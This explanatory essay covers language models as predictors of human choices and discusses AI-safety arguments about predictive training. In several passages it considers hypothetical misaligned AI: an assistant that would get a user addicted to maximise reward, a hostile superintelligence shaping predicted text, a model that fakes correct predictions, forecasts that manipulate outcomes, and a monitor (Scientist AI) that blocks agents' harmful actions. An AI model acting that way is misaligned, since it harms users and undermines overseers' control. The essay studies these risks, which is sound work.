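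Language models can put too much weight on what people say they will do. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used records of 42 people playing a game. In each round, players could talk to a chatbot before choosing whether to cooperate with it or cheat it for a larger gain. Eight open-weight models of moderate size, with reasoning switched off, then predicted each decision. Seeing the round's conversation raised their accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent when players did what they had said they would do, and lowered it from 65 to 17 per cent when players broke their word. When players announced a choice they had not made earlier in that game, they kept to it 40 per cent of the time, but the models gave this an average probability of 69 per cent. This is a hard case because the game rewards false promises, whereas an anonymous survey gives people less reason to mislead.

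### How well models predict human choices

The ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. A baker who wants to know how many cakes will sell only needs to predict what customers will buy, and all three accounts of Sam lead to the same prediction.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the best-known general predictor of human choices. Centaur is Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers wrote the experiments out as text and counted only the people's responses towards the loss. On people who were not in the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 natural-log units per choice, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama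 without the extra training. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. It also predicted choices better than Llama without the extra training in new kinds of experiment, including one on logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover.

Critics doubted that Centaur was using the tasks at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in people's sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions of four experiments with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have answered "J" every time, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants'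 choices and still outperformed the psychologists' models on all four experiments.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, used smaller models trained on the same data to test this criticism on 27 experiments. Removing the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse. But when they replaced what participants saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance. So past choices alone don't explain the models' overall success, though they may in a few tasks.

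Oh and Gobet also found that, on familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, and adding more participants of the same kind helped less and less. On 18 new experiments, larger models were clearly better, but only three of the 14 models trained on the psychology data beat the best model that had not been trained on it. A full model of human preferences would have to work in situations unlike any on record, where these predictors are weakest.

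The newest large comparison partly supports the hypothesis. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 people. Base models predicted these responses better than the same models after the further training that turns them into assistants, and newer base models did better than older ones. Training on text alone therefore teaches a model a good deal about how people behave, including their mistakes. However, telling the models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results hardly improved their predictions of that person's responses.

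Models seem to predict a person better when they have a longer record of that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes models that read interviews with particular people and then answer surveys on their behalf. The score is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently the person repeats their own answers two weeks later. With interviews and earlier survey answers, the models scored 0.86 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 when they had only demographic facts. They scored 0.66 on economic games, so opinions were easier to predict than choices.

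Models do best at predicting what people in general approve of. According to *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' average judgements of everyday behaviour more accurately than nearly every individual did, and its predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in those judgements. But averages can hide disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models' choices match the majority's on whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, but often show almost absolute preferences where people are divided.

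### From predicting values to acting on them

A model can predict what people value without acting to promote it, just as a swindler may know exactly what a victim cares about and use that knowledge against them. To build a helpful system, developers have to make the predicted values the goal of whatever process chooses the system's actions.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found a related gap in six language models, whose stated values often didn't match the actions they chose. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that the mismatch persisted even when models first reasoned explicitly about their values, and that checking and rewriting the final reply reduced it more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. Although these studies are about the values models state as their own, they give us reason not to assume that a model that describes human values well will act on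 them.

Making inferred values the goal is also dangerous because an agent can change the behaviour from which it infers them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising, where a system may conclude from the resulting sales that people really like the product. For a more extreme case, suppose an assistant could get Sam addicted to a simple game. It is 99 per cent sure that this would be bad for Sam, but sees a 1 per cent chance that whatever the addicted Sam seeks is what Sam truly values. Serving Sam normally is worth 10 points. Because an addicted Sam would be so easy to satisfy, causing the addiction would be worth 2,000 points if those cravings were Sam's true values, and nothing if they weren't. Its expected value is therefore 20 points, so an assistant that maximises expected reward would cause the addiction.

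## How capable could a system trained only to predict become?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that a model trained to predict what people write could become more capable than they are. He says the view that it could at best copy them exactly confuses predicting a text with producing one.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

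One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns a text into a string of digits that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Somebody can easily write a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its original text, by choosing the texts first and computing their hashes. A predictor sees each hash before the text, so it has to reverse the hash to predict what comes next.

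A more everyday example is a pupil who forgets to carry and writes that 47 + 38 is 75. The pupil only has to make the mistake, but a predictor that expects 75 has to know both how addition works and what this pupil does wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who convincingly plays someone's errors without being equally prone to them. Text also includes things that nobody chose, such as experimental results. The scientists had to run the experiment to learn the result, but a perfect predictor would give that result as high a probability as the methods section allows.

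A perfect score therefore requires more than human skill, but training may not get a model close to one. Suppose the hidden text behind each hash is a string of 20 random letters. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would have almost no loss. Trying all the strings at a trillion per second would take about 600 million years, so any feasible model has to give each letter a probability of about 1/26, for a loss of 94 bits per string. A model a thousand times larger would do no better. A model can learn from such pages what a list of hashes looks like, but not how to reverse a hash.

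Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that we can't infer much from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he meant only that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, which is true of nearly every task, including calculating digits of π. That narrower claim seems right. How far a model improves depends on how much of the remaining loss it can feasibly remove.

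Another problem is that a model that perfectly predicts the pupil's sum still writes the wrong answer, 75. Even if the model has more skill than the people it learned from, someone has to find a way to make it use that skill.

### A chess player better than its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found one way to do this. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. They gave the models neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300, and a third on players up to 1,500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

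The first two models reached a rating of about 1,500. That put the model trained on the weakest players nearly 500 points above them. On rating scales of this kind, a player with a 500-point lead can expect to score about 95 per cent of the available game points. The third model did not surpass the players it was trained on.

The gains depended on a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves in the proportions the model predicts. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose that 40 per cent of weak players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among three blunders. If the model predicts these proportions, the program plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost every time near 0, because only 20 per cent of players make each blunder.

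Zhang and colleagues prove that some such step is necessary if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model's average result then equals the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's.

Voting removes only the mistakes that differ from player to player. If 60 per cent of weak players make the same mistake in a position, a program that takes the most likely move makes it every time. This may be why the third model didn't improve. In common positions, the stronger players' moves varied less, so there were fewer individual mistakes to remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in the same way.

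The improvement at low temperature also came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model still chose Stockfish's preferred move only about 30 per cent of the time, up from 23. The researchers say they have no evidence that the model found solutions a human expert couldn't.

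### Combining what different people know

Later work found other ways for a model to surpass its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with text about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. The experiment reproduced the chess result with facts in place of moves. When each expert had 20 per cent of the facts right and their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly.

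Voting fails if most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. Suppose a doctor is right about 90 per cent of medical questions and 30 per cent of legal ones, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each averages 60 per cent. If the doctor writes 80 per cent of the medical text and the lawyer 80 per cent of the legal text, a model that gives answers in the same proportions as the text is right 78 per cent of the time on both subjects (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). If both write equally about everything, the model is right 60 per cent of the time. In the experiments, models were almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own fields.

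Questions that none of the sources could answer are harder. One expert may know who founded a company and another where that person was born, while neither knows where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It learned nearly all the separate facts but correctly answered only 34 per cent of the questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the training text raised the score to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60 per cent, because each step then needed only one expert's knowledge.

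These results show that human-made data don't limit a predictor to the ability of any one person. A model that combines what millions of people know could be far more useful than an expert. But the simulated experts' facts all appeared somewhere in the training text. Abreu and colleagues note that their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. To discover them, a system probably needs either a record of the relevant facts or a way to get them by trial and error.

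### Simulating the people who wrote the text

Some researchers call a model trained this way a *simulator*. To continue a text well, the model has to infer what sort of writer or process produced it and what would come next. If the text is a conversation between a detective and a thief, the continuation needs a detective who wants to catch the thief and a thief who wants to escape. The model can write both parts without sharing either goal, much as a weather simulation can produce storms without having any goal.

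A predictor's ability is separate from the ability of whoever it is predicting. If a chess record begins with several beginner's mistakes, an excellent predictor should predict more of them. A better predictor can therefore give worse answers when the question looks like one a careless person would answer.

A system trained only to predict can produce goal-directed behaviour even if it has no goals of its own. An accurate prediction of a swindler's next email is a convincing fraudulent email, and someone who falls for it loses money whether the goal belonged to the model or to the swindler it was predicting.

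Yudkowsky rejects both "simulator" and "imitator", arguing that predicting a mind may require a very different and more capable one. A reader replied that he had shown only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of system the training produces. A system that scores well might be a collection of rules of thumb, a detailed model of the world, or something with its own aims that predicts well for other reasons.

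In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues ask how people could use a very powerful system if it turns out to be a predictor. They think it would have to model much more than individual authors, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They compare the process that collects the training text to a camera. The model learns what this camera would record, and giving it a text to continue amounts to asking what else the camera would show if it had recorded that text.

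You can therefore pose a question by choosing the opening of a document. Hubinger and colleagues tried this with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution, as a real article with that title probably would. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, an organisation that works on alignment, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution.

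The new heading required only that the document claim to have a solution, which is easier than having one. The same difficulty arises with a security camera pointed at a diamond. You can ask what would happen if the camera showed the diamond in its place, but that could be true either because the diamond is safe or because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens.

### Asking for more than people could write

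A predictor might give superhuman answers if we showed it the start of a document that only a superhuman author could finish, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that this becomes dangerous as the request becomes less plausible. Suppose the predictor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile, superintelligent AI already exists and would produce whatever text we asked for, and a 10 per cent chance that human researchers will write some useful paper this year. If we show it the start of that paper, the probability that the hostile AI is the author is about 1 per cent. If we instead ask for a breakthrough that people had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making, that probability rises to about 99 per cent, and the most accurate continuation is whatever the hostile AI would want us to read.

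They consider several ways to reduce this risk. The prompt could describe a world in which a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips, making new AI systems less likely. Users could also ask many modest questions in parallel instead of a single ambitious one. Feeding each answer into the next question works less well, because a year's research appearing overnight is itself implausible, and becomes more so with every round. They conclude that no choice of text can safely get anything beyond what some conceivable human society could have written.

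This argument depends on a predictor with consistent beliefs about the world and about where its training text comes from. The models that Hubinger and colleagues tried lacked such consistency. One often classified the same news article as genuine if it was dated before 2022, fake if the date was 2050, and genuine again if it was 2100. It also accepted reports of American midterm elections in odd-numbered years, when none are held. Those models are now old, so they are weak evidence about the beliefs of current ones. But the calculation applies even without a hostile superintelligence. If a request is unlikely to have an honest answer, an accurate predictor should predict a hoax, a joke or a piece of fiction, which limits how much skill anyone can get from it by asking.

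### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model's predictions don't affect text written before its training began, but a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance *p* that a new shop will survive its first year. Customers prefer shops that they expect to last, so the true chance is

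0.6 + 0.2*p*

If the newspaper prints 70 per cent, the true chance becomes 74 per cent. If it corrects the forecast to 74, the true chance becomes 74.8, and with further corrections it approaches 75. If the newspaper prints 75 per cent, the true chance is exactly 75 per cent, since 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 is 0.75. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable.

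The fixed point does not have the best score, however. With squared error, the expected penalty for printing *p* works out as

0.6 − *p* + 0.6*p*²

This is 0.1875 at 75 per cent, but its lowest value, 0.1833, is at about 83 per cent. The true chance is then only about 77 per cent, so the forecast is too high. It still scores better because it makes survival more certain, and more certain events are easier to predict. The shop example has the same mathematical form as a biased-coin example by Perdomo and colleagues. They prove that repeated correction leads to a fixed point if the outcome doesn't respond too strongly to the forecast and certain other conditions hold. Under similar conditions, the fixed point is close to the best-scoring forecast.

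When people respond more strongly, accuracy alone may not determine the forecast. Suppose a bank has a 95 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast puts the chance of failure above 50 per cent, because customers will rush to withdraw their money, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. Forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent would then both be accurate, but publishing the second would probably ruin the bank. For traffic, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once published, because drivers avoid a road if they expect a jam and fill it if they don't.

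These effects are common when a prediction concerns people. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), they occur in every such case, but that seems too strong because a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing. The effects can also be the purpose of a forecast. For example, a doctor who predicts a disease early hopes that treatment will make the prediction false.

### Would training on prediction teach a system to manipulate?

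The forecast of 83 per cent gets its better score by influencing the shop's customers. A powerful predictor might do the same on a larger scale, so it matters whether training would reward it for that. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that ordinary training wouldn't. The next word of a training text already exists when the model guesses it, so no guess can alter it. Byrnes calls this *postdiction*, and points out that language models learn this way even if people later use them to forecast the future.

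The training method also matters. Gradient descent calculates how to change each parameter to make the observed answer more likely, and it treats that answer as fixed. Suppose a model happened to corrupt the computer's memory in a way that made its predictions appear correct. Training by trial and error would keep and refine this behavior because it raised the score. Gradient descent would have no particular tendency to do so, because its calculation covers only the intended steps from input to prediction.

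The shop forecast shows the same difference. A learner that repeatedly adjusts its forecast towards the outcomes it observes settles at 75 per cent, while one that tries different forecasts and keeps whichever scores best settles at 83 per cent.

A predictor can still drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts if people use it carelessly. Byrnes imagines investors who secretly watch a model's share price forecasts while it is learning. They buy when it forecasts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Its forecasts of rises therefore come true more often than its forecasts of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls, without ever planning to influence the market. Byrnes suggests telling the model when people have acted on its forecasts, so that it can learn why the price really rose.

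An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), describes a more worrying case. Researchers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about whatever it names. Suppose the model assigns a higher probability to pyrite than to hematite, but articles about hematite are easier to predict. If the model chooses its answer by comparing whole predicted futures, it may answer "hematite" because the articles that follow would be easier to predict.

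A reader, interstice, replied that this depends on how the program chooses its answer. The single most likely sequence may begin with "hematite" even if "pyrite" is the more likely answer, because the probability of "pyrite" is spread over many possible articles. But a program that picks its answer at random according to the model's probabilities will still output "pyrite" more often. Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that a practical system, which relies on rough shortcuts as people do, would always follow it.

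Interstice also pointed out that gradient descent corrects each prediction separately. If a model wrote a plea for easier data in the middle of a news report, training would make the plea less likely because it would be a bad prediction of the next words, even if it would have led to easier data later. Training on data that depend on the model's answers should lead to some fixed point, though not necessarily the most accurate one. So a system might end up making strange, self-fulfilling forecasts without having searched for the ones that served it best.

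These arguments concern what training rewards, but a critic of Byrnes's later essay answered that a model can have goals that training never rewarded. Many models may predict equally well, and training may produce one that plans and deceives if it happens to be simpler than the rest. Byrnes replied that a predictor doesn't need to plan actions in the real world, so a model without that ability should be simpler. The critic thought planning might require little beyond the abilities that good prediction needs, such as searching through possible explanations. Neither had an experiment to settle the question. Byrnes's position seems stronger for models of modest ability than for one that can predict skilled planners, since the latter already contains much of what planning requires.

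Even if Byrnes is right, the guarantee applies only to the predictor. He doubts that prediction alone will lead to general intelligence and expects the predictor to be one part of a system that also learns from rewards. Once the system's outputs affect its score, training can reward manipulation directly.

### A predictor kept free of goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has proposed building a powerful AI that only makes predictions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty as probabilities, and neither chooses actions to pursue a goal. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

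Such a system would treat text differently than a base language model does. Suppose ten websites repeat a false claim from the same press release. A text predictor should expect an eleventh site to repeat it. A Scientist AI should infer that all ten copies came from one mistaken source, and should not become much more confident that the claim is true. This would avoid the problem of the pupil's sum, where the best prediction of what somebody will write is a wrong answer. Training such a system is difficult because, although log loss can score a prediction of what a website says, for many important questions nobody has the true answer to score against, as with the diamond behind the camera.

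One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a safeguard for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the probability were too high. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one in a million chance of disaster, would cause a disaster about every 100 days on average. The forecasts would have to be accurate for extremely rare events, and the earlier results on approximations to Solomonoff's predictor show that a low average loss doesn't ensure this.

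Predictors are also easy to turn into agents. Someone can ask a predictor which of several actions is most likely to make a company profitable, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program can run this loop without human help, and AIXI, the ideal agent, is little more than a predictor with a rule for choosing actions. The camera problem also arises in this loop. If the program picks whichever action the model predicts will lead to the most smiling faces on camera, it may pick one that produces smiles without making anybody happy.

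Companies have strong reasons to build such loops, because customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that only gives advice. Bengio's safeguard could make these agents safer, but only if the people who run them choose to use it or are required to. Even if his proposal works as designed, there could therefore still be many dangerous agents.

### Where the evidence comes from

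The leading systems of 2026 are not pure predictors, because their developers also train them on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that the question of what a model trained only on human text could do was already "academic in 2024". *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling a system a next-token predictor explains little about what happens inside it. People also learn by predicting what they will see and hear next, and nobody takes this as a full description of human thought.

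We therefore can't judge from the achievements of current systems how far prediction alone would go. Base models are better evidence, but they are awkward to test because they continue the text they are given, whether or not that answers the question. When Hubinger and colleagues gave their prompts to a base model and always took the most likely token, the setting that had made the chess models stronger, it mostly repeated itself or reproduced passages it had memorised. A base model may answer poorly because of the prompt or the temperature, so it is hard to measure the most it can do.
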